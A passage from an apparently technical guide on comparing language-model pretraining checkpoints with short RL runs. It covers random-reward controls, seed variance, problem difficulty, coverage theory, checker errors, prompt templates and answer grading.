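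They also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 random-reward runs. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The model apparently needed only a cue to do mathematics during training. Mao and colleagues interpret this as evidence of dormant capability, but allow that the change may be shallow. For example, the model may have become more reliable at producing answers it could already find. They did not measure pass@k, which would help settle the question.

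### Making the comparison fair

The safest use of short runs is to compare checkpoints from a single pretraining run. These share an architecture, a tokeniser and most of their data, which removes many of the differences that separate Qwen from Llama. The comparison is less safe when the data changes between checkpoints. Mao and colleagues saw the response to random rewards jump within 5 billion tokens of the start of mid-training, so comparing checkpoints from before and after that point would measure the new data's style as well as any new skill. A single surprising result between neighbouring checkpoints is also worth repeating, because Zhao and colleagues' two mixtures looked alike at the start but settled on different styles.

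The test problems should be newer than the pretraining data. Contamination is a particular danger when comparing checkpoints, because later ones have trained on more of the corpus and so on more copies of any leaked test. Scores could therefore rise steadily even if the model's reasoning had not changed. New exams are small, however (AIME has 30 problems a year), so a problem generator like the ones Wu and Mao used is often more practical. Generated problems rule out memorised answers, though the model may still have trained on many problems of the same type.

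Developers should measure the starting score as carefully as the final one. They should use the best prompt they can find, after trying few-shot examples and a version without the chat template, because any points lost to a poor prompt will later be counted as gains from the run.

A random-reward control trains the same checkpoint with the same settings but assigns rewards by coin toss. It needs several runs. If half of them produce a large jump, as at the first mid-training checkpoint in Mao and colleagues' study, a single run will miss the effect half the time, and four runs will all miss it about one time in sixteen. The developer should compare averages, since the best of many random runs can look impressive by luck.

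A model is learning from the feedback if it gains far more with correct rewards than with random ones. If the two gains are similar, the feedback did not cause them, and the likely causes are a change of style, a poor starting prompt or, on older tests, recalled answers. A model that goes from 13.5% to 70% on new problems with random rewards must already have had most of what it needed to solve them, so its prompted score was much too low.

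## Choosing checkpoints: how early in pretraining RL works

Checkpoints from a single pretraining run are the safest to compare, but one run may save hundreds, and RL does nothing for the earliest. The amount of pretraining needed before RL helps varies widely. In a small model pretrained on math-heavy text, direct RL raised a grade-school math score after 4 billion tokens of pretraining. In a larger model pretrained mostly on web pages, RL on simple arithmetic problems did little until somewhere between 460 and 840 billion tokens. The timing depends on the pretraining data, the task and the size of the RL run, and near the threshold, chance also affects the result.

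### A one-billion-weight model

The most direct evidence comes from Bansal and colleagues, who pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens from DOLMino, a high-quality portion of the text behind the open OLMo 2 models, and saved checkpoints along the way. About 60% of DOLMino is web text and 20% is math, and the rest includes Wikipedia, scientific papers and question-and-answer pages. Public checkpoints were available, but they explain in a companion post that open models often train on trillions of tokens, which makes it hard to measure how much math those models have seen.

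From each checkpoint the researchers started several separate runs on the same questions:

- direct RL with GRPO
- SFT on one written solution per question
- the same SFT followed by RL, which is the standard sequence
- SFT on every available solution, about 23 per question, with and without RL afterwards

The questions came from OpenMathInstruct, a collection of solved problems modelled on GSM8K and MATH. For the easier test, the researchers trained on the GSM8K-like problems and evaluated on GSM8K. For the harder one, they trained on the whole collection, which is mostly MATH-like, and evaluated on MATH. The reward depended on the final answer, with a format reward of 0.1. They continued every run until it stopped improving.

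### Grade-school and competition problems

After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the base checkpoint solved about 2% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt. Direct RL raised that to about 18%. Under the Chinchilla rule of thumb, a model of this size uses compute most efficiently when trained on about 20 billion tokens, so this checkpoint was still badly undertrained.

A 2% success rate is low, but with 32 rollouts per problem, many groups could still contain a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce.

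By 10 billion tokens, direct RL beat SFT on pass@1 and matched SFT followed by RL, even though it never trained on a worked solution. But with all 23 solutions per question, SFT followed by RL had the best pass@1. As with Qwen2.5-32B, the model could learn more with good examples than from its own attempts alone.

On MATH, direct RL improved every checkpoint by 5 to 10 points but never caught up with SFT, alone or followed by RL. The researchers tried two ways to close the gap. In one, they pretrained a model with 4 billion weights on the same 50 billion tokens. The larger model scored higher both before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL than the smaller one, and the gap remained. In the other, they kept the model at 1 billion weights and mixed another 10 billion tokens of math-heavy text into its pretraining. That model gained much more from direct RL, which matched SFT and came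 closer to SFT followed by RL.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that targeted data matters more than model size. But the data they added includes about 1.1 billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model had been trained on the kind of problem in the test. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues saw the largest gains on MATH in models pretrained on MATH-like problems. A checkpoint's response to RL on a benchmark may therefore depend heavily on how many similar solutions it was trained on.

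The larger model was better at math than the small one both before and after RL, but its gain was no larger. A developer comparing models of different sizes should therefore look at the final score as well as the gain.

### Side effects on other skills

The researchers also tested the trained models on six general, non-math benchmarks. SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while direct RL left it almost unchanged. Direct RL is therefore useful for testing one trained copy on several skills, because a drop caused by SFT could be mistaken for a weakness of the checkpoint. But direct RL can also lower scores. DeepSeek-R1-Zero lost 12 points on IF-Eval in a run that rewarded one particular format for thousands of steps.

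Bansal and colleagues also combined the two methods by averaging an RL update and an SFT update at every step. This preserved general skills about as well as direct RL and gave the best pass@32 of the methods that used one solution per question, but its pass@1 was lower than with either method alone. It also needs written solutions, so it is less suitable for testing what a model can do unaided.

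### Two runs with the same training reward

Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, direct RL brought a large improvement on GSM8K with some random seeds and almost none with others. The seed is the number that determines the random choices in a training run.

Bansal and colleagues plot two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint that differ only in their seed. The training rewards were nearly identical, so a developer watching only those curves would think both runs had succeeded. Halfway through, the runs' rewards on held-out problems diverged. The worse run reached only about 10%, which came from the format reward, because it had learned how to present an answer but hardly ever found the right one. On GSM8K, its pass@1 barely rose and its pass@32 fell.

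The researchers suggest that the models in the failed runs learned superficial patterns or memorised the training problems. Memorisation is plausible because their settings call for ten passes through the training set. A model that has memorised the answers can get full reward without solving the problems, so reward on new problems is a better measure of progress.

For these early checkpoints, the researchers ran four seeds and reported the best, so their results, including the rise from 2% to 18%, look better than a typical run would. One clear success on new problems is still enough to show that RL *can* work at 4 billion tokens.

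One failed run does not show that a checkpoint lacks a skill. If a quarter of runs succeed at a given checkpoint, four runs will all fail about 32% of the time, and it takes eleven runs to bring that chance below 5%. Some failures may also share a cause, such as problems that are too hard, and repeating the run with new seeds would not reveal it.

### From the February version to the June version

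An earlier write-up, *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February with the same results for GSM8K. It covered only the 1-billion-weight model and left open whether more data or a larger model would close the gap on MATH. The June paper added experiments on this question, the general benchmarks, and the SFT runs on all 23 solutions. The February version states that the early results are the best of four seeds, whereas the main text of the June paper mentions only that it reports runs with "non-trivial performance".

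Both versions describe long runs. GRPO training took several days on data-centre GPUs. The published settings are 512 problems per step, 32 rollouts per problem and ten passes through the data. With roughly 80,000 GSM8K-like problems, that would be about 1,560 steps and 25 million rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used nearly five times fewer rollouts, though with a far larger model and much longer responses. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about runs of a few hundred steps.

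The results also come from models with 1 to 4 billion weights, pretrained on at most 60 billion tokens, and the RL used only math problems. The pretraining text contained more math than a typical web corpus, and the February version warns that a model trained mostly on web text might behave differently.

### Short runs on public checkpoints

Mao and colleagues ran RL on 25 OLMo2-7B checkpoints from pretraining, where web pages dominate the data, and 12 from mid-training. The runs were short, with 500 steps each using one problem and four rollouts, for a total of 2,000 rollouts per run, and they trained only a small set of added weights. All 444 arithmetic runs, including those with random rewards, together used fewer than 900,000 rollouts, about a sixth of the number in DeepSeek's single run.

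They also tested two other skills. In the lookup task, the prompt lists facts about invented people, and the model has to use one or two of them to work out, for example, where somebody's teacher lives. The code task uses MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The table shows percentage accuracy at some checkpoints, before and after RL with correct rewards. The arithmetic column gives the lowest and highest of four runs. The lookup column gives the better of two runs, and the code column gives a single run, except in mid-training, where it gives the best of four.

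| Tokens of pretraining | Arithmetic before | Arithmetic after | Lookup before | Lookup after | Code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.0 | 0.0–0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 462 billion | 3.5 | 3.5–8.5 | 3.0 | 97.5 | 0.5 |
| 839 billion | 3.5 | 16.5–55.0 | 22.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| 1,259 billion | 2.0 | 1.5–72.5 | 27.0 | 99.0 | 0.5 |
| 2,098 billion | 1.0 | 19.0–79.5 | 20.0 | 99.5 | 11.0 |
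| 2,937 billion | 2.5 | 73.5–86.0 | 5.0 | 99.0 | 0.5 |
| 3,896 billion (end) | 2.5 | 61.5–90.5 | 9.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 billion into mid-training | 13.5 | 98.5–100.0 | 55.0 | 99.5 | 23.0 |

Lookup, arithmetic and code start responding to RL at very different points in pretraining. At 462 billion tokens, a short run raised lookup from 3% to 97.5%, and the model answered 94 of the 96 questions that required combining two facts. The same checkpoint barely improved on arithmetic. Code hardly responded until mid-training, when every run reached at least 16.5%. Each earlier checkpoint had only one run, so a few of the scores of zero may be bad luck, and the 11% at 2,098 billion tokens suggests that the model had some coding skill before mid-training. A checkpoint that fails to respond on one task may still respond strongly on another.

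A developer could hardly have predicted these changes from the scores before RL. On arithmetic, the starting score stayed below 10% throughout pretraining, while the best score after RL rose from 0.5% to about 90%. On lookup, the starting score rose to 27% and then fell to 5%, but a short RL run brought the model to about 99% each time.

The random seed affected results at much later checkpoints than in Bansal and colleagues' study. At 1,259 billion tokens, three of the four arithmetic runs finished between 57.0% and 72.5%, and the other at 1.5%. Of the 100 correct-reward runs on pretraining checkpoints, 15 ended between 16.5% and 20%, as if they had learned only one kind of problem. Longer runs or larger groups of rollouts might have improved some of them.

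SmolLM2-1.7B needed far more pretraining before RL worked. Correct rewards produced scores of 3% or less at three checkpoints, the last after about 10 trillion tokens. At the fourth, after 10.75 trillion tokens, two runs reached 54% and 78%. Those 10.75 trillion tokens are more than 2,000 times as much text as Bansal and colleagues' model had been trained on when RL first helped it, though the two studies also used different problems and very different amounts of RL.

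The data probably explains much of the difference. DOLMino appears to be the same 50-billion-token mixture used to mid-train OLMo2-7B, which includes GSM-style solutions and the GSM8K training problems. If so, Bansal and colleagues' model was trained on this material from the start, whereas OLMo2-7B was first trained on almost 4 trillion tokens of broader text. The number of tokens a model has been trained on is therefore a poor guide to whether RL will work on it.

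### A skill that greedy answers hide

A toy experiment shows how a base model can seem unable to do a task and then master it within a few steps of RL. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the parity problem, in which the model has to find the product of 50 bits, each written as +1 or −1. Three-quarters of the training examples gave only the answer, and the rest showed the calculation one bit at a time. Learning to give the answer directly is very hard, but each step of the bit-by-bit calculation is easy.

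The model learned the long method but used it only about a quarter of the time, in proportion to its training data. Otherwise it guessed with a short answer. Sampled at random, it would be right about 62.5% of the time, because the long method is reliable and half of the guesses are right. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, it guessed every time and scored 50%. Further pretraining on millions of sequences did not help. RL rewarded the long answers more often because they were more often right, and accuracy rose to 100% almost immediately.

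When Tsilivis and colleagues started GRPO too early in pretraining, the responses grew longer but the model sometimes failed to solve new examples. Only later checkpoints improved quickly. A developer who saw responses lengthen at an early checkpoint might mistake this for reasoning when the model had not yet learned the method.

The parity models had a fixed task and a known solution in their data, so the change is much cleaner than it would be in a language model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more gradual trend for ordinary math in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained a 1-billion-weight model on math text and applied RL to checkpoints taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens. With the same amount of RL, checkpoints with more pretraining scored higher and improved faster.

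Starting RL early may still be a poor use of computing. In their main experiments, on chess models, Shen and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing between pretraining and RL. When the total was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. These chess models had SFT before RL, so the figures may not apply to direct RL. But an early checkpoint can be worth testing even if nobody would want to build a product from it.

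### Spacing the checkpoints

The evidence favours starting with a coarse scan in which each checkpoint has seen about twice as many tokens as the one before. For a 50-billion-token run, the checkpoints might be at 3, 6, 12, 25 and 50 billion tokens. Even spacing puts most of the runs late in pretraining, when the change on tasks such as lookup may already be over. Once the scan shows where the response to RL begins, the developer can add checkpoints in that interval. The scan should also include one checkpoint just before and one just after any change in the data mixture.

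Differences between neighbouring checkpoints can be misleading, even with several seeds. On arithmetic, Mao and colleagues' four runs averaged about 80% at 2,937 billion tokens, 31% at 3,020 billion, and 86% at 3,532 billion. Testing only the first two checkpoints would have suggested that the model had lost most of its skill. The 31% average describes none of the four runs, since three finished at 19% or less and one at 79%. Testing six checkpoints with four seeds each is usually better than testing 24 checkpoints once.

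### Few-shot prompts and grading

Bansal and colleagues gave the base checkpoints eight solved examples after trying only zero, one and eight on GSM8K, and one and eight on MATH. Another model might do better with four or sixteen, so a developer should keep adding examples until the score stops rising, and choose the number using problems outside the test set. The trained models needed no examples because RL had already taught them the format.

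Examples also help with grading, because they show the model where an answer ends. Mao and colleagues used no examples, and some of their models ran on into a new question, which could cause grading errors. When they graded only the text before the first blank line or new question, OLMo-3-7B's score at the end of pretraining rose from 15.5% to 53%. Two RL runs from that checkpoint averaged 92%, so about half of the apparent 76-point gain came from how they had graded the starting model. This estimate is rough because they did not regrade the trained models the same way.

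### The learning rate at each checkpoint

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually keep it high for much of pretraining and then lower it. At a high rate, the weights keep jumping around a good setting, so a model often improves noticeably when the rate comes down, even with little new text. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may therefore look weaker than the final model partly because its learning rate was still high.

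Bansal and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a smooth curve to a tenth of its peak, so they saved their 4-billion-token checkpoint near the peak rate and their last checkpoint at the lowest. They started RL directly from the saved weights, so their comparison across checkpoints reflects the difference in learning rate as well as the extra text. Mao and colleagues point out that the learning-rate schedule and the data both changed at the start of mid-training. Both changes may have contributed to the jump in the response to RL at that point.

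A developer can remove much of the difference by continuing to pretrain each checkpoint for a short, fixed number of tokens while lowering the learning rate to the same final value, and then starting RL. This takes some compute and gives every checkpoint a little extra training, which matters most for the earliest ones. Starting RL with or without this step can work if the developer treats all the checkpoints the same way and reports whether the learning rate was lowered first and over how many tokens.

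## Choosing the problems and the reward

GRPO reinforces correct answers that a checkpoint already produces occasionally, so what a run can reveal depends largely on the choice of problems. A checkpoint that fails every attempt at a hard set learns nothing from it, even if it would have improved quickly on a slightly easier one.

### How many problems give a signal

Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, call a group of rollouts silent when all of them are right or all are wrong, since GRPO learns only from mixed groups. If the model solves a problem with probability p and the group has G rollouts, all of them are right with probability pᴳ and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

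$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate per attempt | Mixed groups with 8 rollouts | Mixed groups with 32 rollouts | Mixed groups in a batch of 512 problems with 32 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1 or 2 |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 15% | 76 |
| 2% | 15% | 48% | 244 |
| 10% | 57% | 97% | 494 |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% | 512 |

Bansal and colleagues used the batch in the last column. Their 4-billion-token checkpoint started at about 2% on GSM8K, and at that rate about 48% of problems get at least one correct answer. At 0.5%, about 15% do. At 0.01%, only one or two problems in the batch have a correct answer to learn from.

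These figures assume that the model's successes are spread evenly over the problems. If they are concentrated on a few, fewer groups are mixed.

Versions of GRPO differ in how much weight they give a group with both correct and incorrect rollouts. With the usual division by the standard deviation, Sha and colleagues prove that the squared advantages add up to the same total whether one rollout is correct or half of them are. Liu and colleagues recommend dropping the division, which makes the total proportional to k(G − k), where k is the number of correct rollouts in a group of G. In a group of 32, the total is then about eight times as large when half the rollouts are correct as when only one is. Several methods favor problems in that middle range. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) gives priority to problems with success rates near one half, and *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online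 Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) sets one half as its target.

Sha and colleagues measured how often groups were silent in a run short enough to resemble a checkpoint test. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 60 steps on 250 MATH problems, with 8 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. When they picked problems at random, 38% of groups in the first ten steps were silent. Using a smaller model's success rates to choose problems cut that to 14%, though the final score on MATH-500 hardly changed (56.1% against 54.5%, averaged over three runs). Another method, which discards silent groups and generates replacements until the batch is full, reached 60.5% but generated more than twice as many rollouts per step. A developer comparing checkpoints should therefore select problems the same way for all of them and count discarded rollouts in the budget.

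### One base model, four sets of problems

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled every stage of training. They pretrained models with 100 million weights only on arithmetic word problems generated by a program. Each problem starts as a graph of quantities, such as the numbers of lions and elephants in a zoo, linked by the four arithmetic operations. The program turns the graph into text about a zoo, a school or a film festival. The number of operations sets the difficulty. The researchers could check every step against the graph, and they counted an answer as correct only if all the steps and the final result were right.

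After training on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, the base model could solve nearly all such problems within 128 attempts, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. Each GRPO run then started from this model and used about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. At 1,024 problems per step, one pass through the data takes about 200 steps, so these runs are closer to a short run than most published ones.

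On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range the model trained on. On the longer problems, training on 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds new ability only when pretraining has left the model room to improve on the task and the RL problems are at the model's "edge of competence", where it fails most attempts but not all.

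The training reward rose on the 9–12 and 11–14 sets and stalled on the other two. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also improved the model on problems with 15 to 20, but a developer who had tried only the 17–20 set would have seen a flat curve and might have decided that the same model could not learn long problems. On the 7–10 set, where the reward also stalled, the model already solved most of the problems. A developer can easily tell these two cases apart by checking whether the curve is flat near zero or near the top of the scale.

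In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the RL problems at 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of harder problems, those near ten operations, in the pretraining data. Models pretrained on more of these problems scored higher both before and after RL. The gain from RL was largest when these problems made up 20% of pretraining, with pass@128 on problems of 15 to 20 operations rising by more than 22 points, and smaller when pretraining covered them more fully. A later checkpoint can therefore gain less than an earlier one on the same problems because it has less left to learn.

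The subject matter of the problems also affected what RL could improve. The researchers pretrained models on zoo problems of every length plus a small share of school problems with only two operations, then ran RL on an equal mixture of zoo and school problems. When school problems had made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the models did not learn to solve the longer ones. With 1%, RL improved performance on school problems with up to 20 operations. In a related experiment, a model with that 1% exposure hardly improved on school problems when RL used zoo problems almost exclusively. Making school problems 10% of the RL set raised pass@128 on them by more than 76 points. A developer who wants to test a skill in a particular setting should therefore draw some of the training problems from that setting.

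Zhang and colleagues also compared RL with mid-training under a fixed compute budget. Their mid-training was further next-token prediction, mostly on problems with 11 to 14 operations. By their accounting, one RL step used as much compute as mid-training on about 21 million tokens. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Using 80% of the budget for RL worked best on those problems, while using 20% gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14. But with budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, RL alone gave the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. This suggests that well-chosen data before RL matters most when the RL budget is small, as it is in a short run.

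The models were tiny and had never trained on ordinary text. A checkpoint pretrained on web pages, by contrast, has no single level of difficulty at which it starts to fail, because two problems with the same number of steps can require quite different knowledge. The developer has to measure which problems are at the limit of its ability.

### Coverage: the probability of good answers

Theorists use the term coverage for how much probability a model gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coverage coefficient. It compares the best model that training could produce, π*, with the base model, and takes the largest ratio between the probabilities they give to any answer y to any problem x:

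$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the best model always gives a certain answer and the base model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, the coefficient is at least 10,000. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one would have to draw from the base model to get a good one, so a large coefficient means poor coverage.

Their main negative result is a lower bound on computing time. In the worst case, any algorithm that can draw answers from the model and have some of them scored needs a number of draws on the order of the coverage coefficient, unless it has a large share of all possible answers scored. The bound has a ceiling, which depends on how strongly training penalises moving away from the base model. The proof hides a single good answer among many, so the algorithm must either keep drawing until the model produces it or search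 blindly through possible settings of the weights.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws many answers but has only the informative ones scored, so the number scored does not have to grow with the coefficient. The number drawn still grows polynomially with it. In mathematics, scoring an answer takes almost no compute and generating one takes a lot, so scoring fewer answers helps little.

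The proofs assume a simplified model that multiplies the base model's probabilities by weights computed from a fixed list of features of each answer. This resembles training only the last layer of a network. The proofs also assume that the best model has this form, and that the goal is to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. GRPO on a full network falls outside these assumptions. The worst case involves only one problem, so there are no easier problems to train on.

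Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask whether pretraining produces good coverage in the first place. They replace the single worst ratio with a coverage profile, the fraction of answers in the data that the model makes at least N times less likely than they are in the data:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y \sim \text{data}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

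Chen and colleagues prove that a low coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best, to work well. With a right-or-wrong reward, its success rate is pass@N. They also prove that next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it improves the usual training loss, and that the bound on coverage does not explicitly depend on the length of the text. This helps explain how a model can assign a low probability to any particular long solution and still find a correct one within a few dozen attempts.

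The theorem on next-token prediction assumes that the model family can represent the data distribution exactly. The analysis also assumes that problems have the same distribution during and after pretraining, and it does not guarantee success on a task unless good answers appear in the data with reasonable frequency. In an experiment on a graph puzzle, the model's fit to the data improved steadily while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the best one to sample from. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that current RL methods can fail without coverage, but say that nobody yet knows the minimal conditions RL needs.

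### When no attempt succeeds

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, show how much changing the problems can matter. The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph from its centre to a named end point. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, for up to 1,000 steps with five rollouts per problem. The model never found a correct path, so it learned nothing from training with a GRPO variant. Three methods designed for sparse rewards also failed.

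The researchers then replaced half of the training set with easier graphs, which had five branches of five nodes, without changing the algorithm. The model learned to solve the hard version, reaching about 85%. Easier problems did not always help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections. Neither method works on the large graph, so the model solved only the easy half of each training set. When the researchers mixed all four kinds of graph in equal parts, the model again learned the hard one. They therefore recommend including every available level of difficulty, since it is hard to tell in advance which one will lead the model to a useful method.

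When no rollout succeeds, a run only samples the untrained model. In 100 steps at Bansal and colleagues' settings, 1.6 million failures would show that the model's average success rate on those problems is almost certainly below two in a million. That rate describes how the model performs when prompted, but it doesn't measure latent capability, because the reward never trained the model. The developer should report such a run as uninformative and repeat it with easier problems in the mix.

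A developer can also create a signal by rewarding progress. *RLVP* (2026) does this for software repair, with a bonus for checkable steps such as running the tests and a penalty for destructive commands. The rewards within a group then differ even if every attempt fails. Two of the methods that failed for Prakash and Buvanesh also gave credit for steps, but they based it on whether attempts continued from each step succeeded. None succeeded when the model itself continued them. When stronger models continued them, many steps earned credit, but training still failed and the outputs often degenerated into repetition. Rewarding steps also makes skill harder to measure, because a rising reward curve may mean only that the model runs the tests more often.

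*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead starts the model partway through a solution and adjusts how much of the solution it is given to keep success rates near a chosen level. This works around the lack of signal, but the model sees parts of solutions, so, as with SFT, the result is weaker evidence of what the checkpoint could already do.

### Sorting problems by the checkpoint's own success rate

Zhang and colleagues advise keeping problems that the model usually fails on one attempt but solves within k attempts. To find them, the developer samples each candidate problem many times with the checkpoint. *LiteResearcher* (2026), a system for training research agents, runs 8 rollouts per problem and keeps those with 1 to 7 correct.

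Eight rollouts are few for an early checkpoint. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a 66% chance of no successes in 8 attempts, so this rule would discard about two-thirds of such problems. With 64 attempts, the chance is about 4%. Sampling 2,000 candidates 64 times each takes 128,000 rollouts, about 8% of the 1.6 million in a 100-step run at Bansal and colleagues' settings. For runs as small as those of Mao and colleagues, which used 2,000 rollouts, the same sampling would take 64 times as many rollouts as the run itself. In that case, it makes more sense to use a generator with adjustable difficulty and briefly check each level.

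Success rates also go out of date as the model learns. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) selects problems first by past results and then by a fresh check, and finds that most of the problems rejected at the second stage had become relatively easy. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) filters problems with the pre-RL model and again with intermediate checkpoints. In a run of a few hundred steps, re-sorting the problems once, about halfway through, is probably enough.

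Sorting makes checkpoints harder to compare, because a difference in gains may come from the problems chosen for each one. But a shared set may suit one checkpoint better than another, as when Mistral-7B collapsed on the hard set that worked well for Qwen2.5-7B. A reasonable compromise is to divide the training set in two. One half is the same for every checkpoint and spans a wide range of difficulty. For the other half, the developer selects problems for each checkpoint from a shared pool using the same rule, such as a success rate between 2% and 50%. If the budget allows, running each half separately will show how much the selection affects the ranking.

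The developer should test every checkpoint on the same problems and should not choose them by success rate. If the test set consisted of problems that a checkpoint had solved once in 8 attempts, for example, many of those successes would be luck, and the checkpoint's score would tend to fall on new samples before any training. The test set should also include problems that no checkpoint can yet solve, because improvement on those would be most informative.

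### Rewarding correct answers only

The checker's mistakes matter more when correct answers are rare. Suppose a checkpoint solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the checker wrongly accepts 1 in 200 incorrect answers. About five incorrect answers will be rewarded for every correct one, so GRPO will mostly reinforce wrong answers. The same checker would do little harm to a model that is right half the time, because only about 1 in 200 of the rewarded answers would be wrong.

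Multiple-choice questions reward guessing. With four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so almost every group of 32 rollouts contains both correct and incorrect answers even if the model knows nothing. *DRIFT* (2026) notes that models can also reach the right option through flawed reasoning. Questions with numerical answers drawn from a wide range are a better choice.

A checker can also reject correct answers, for example when it expects 0.5 and the model writes 1/2. If it rejects half of the correct answers, a success rate of 0.5% becomes 0.25%, and the share of 32-rollout groups that are mixed falls from 15% to 8%. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show how to adjust rewards for both kinds of error so that the updates are right on average. The adjustment needs estimates of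 the error rates, so for a short run, reading a few hundred graded answers from each checkpoint and fixing the checker before training is simpler.

Format should not earn a reward by itself. In Bansal and colleagues' failed seed, the model collected the format reward but hardly ever found the answer. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) adds a bonus to the usual reward only for responses that pass the checker, so a wrong answer can't earn it. It also gives no reward for a correct number in the wrong format. That is a poor rule for base checkpoints, since the strict format penalty in *SimpleRL-Zoo* made Llama-3.1-8B's training collapse. A better rule for a short run is to accept the answer in any recognisable form and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. If a checkpoint needs a small format reward to get started, the developer should give the same one to every checkpoint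 and plot the share of correct answers separately from the total reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested rewards for the reasoning as well as the answer. One version gave 20% of the weight to the final answer and 80% to the share of correct steps. A stricter version rewarded the final answer only if every step was right. Checking the steps raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations and reduced errors in the structure of the reasoning. Partial credit gives a signal even when every final answer is wrong, but it also trains the model on the steps. The stricter version doesn't reward lucky answers, but it makes successes rarer. Both require a key to the steps, which generated problems have and most collections of math problems lack.

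## Setting up the run and its budget

A short run can fail for reasons unrelated to the checkpoint's skill. The prompt may confuse the model, or the learning rate may be too low for a few hundred steps to change much. A short run ends before it can make up for a poor choice, as a long run often does, so the developer has to settle the configuration beforehand and know what a wrong setting looks like in the training curves.

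### The prompt

Developers usually wrap each problem in a template, which is fixed text that makes the model likely to continue with an answer. Liu and colleagues tested six base models on 500 MATH problems with three prompts: DeepSeek's template, which has tags for reasoning and answer; Qwen's chat template, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer; and the bare question. Another language model judged whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models tried to answer most often with DeepSeek's template, while the Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every bare question.

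The choice had a huge effect on scores. The table shows average accuracy on five math tests, before any RL.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Bare question | 33.1% | 38.2% |

Liu and colleagues then ran RL on the 1.5-billion-weight model with each option. Given suitable problems, all three runs ended at about 40%. The gain was about 32 points with DeepSeek's template and 7 with the bare question. As in Wu and colleagues' tests of the larger model, most of the gain with DeepSeek's template only recovered skill that the template had suppressed. The final score with that template also depended more on the training problems, and was lower when the problem set was narrow.

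Before training, a developer can run the same check on each checkpoint, using a few candidate templates and a few hundred problems from outside the test set. Training every checkpoint with the same template makes the results easier to compare, as long as no checkpoint scores near zero with it. For fairness, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested base models with the same prompts as their RL-trained versions, but this still favours the trained models, which have had a whole run to adapt to those prompts.

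### Finding the answer and ending the response

The grading program has to locate the final answer before it can check it. Liu and colleagues used the open-source checker Math-Verify and gave a reward of 1 to any response that contained the correct final answer. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, gave no reward for an answer outside a marked box. They also removed proofs, multi-part questions and any problem whose answer a symbolic-algebra library could not convert to a number. This filtering is worth copying, but the strict box rule is not.

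For an early checkpoint, the program can cut the response where a new question begins, look for a marked answer, and take the last number if there is none. It should process the base model's and the trained model's responses the same way.

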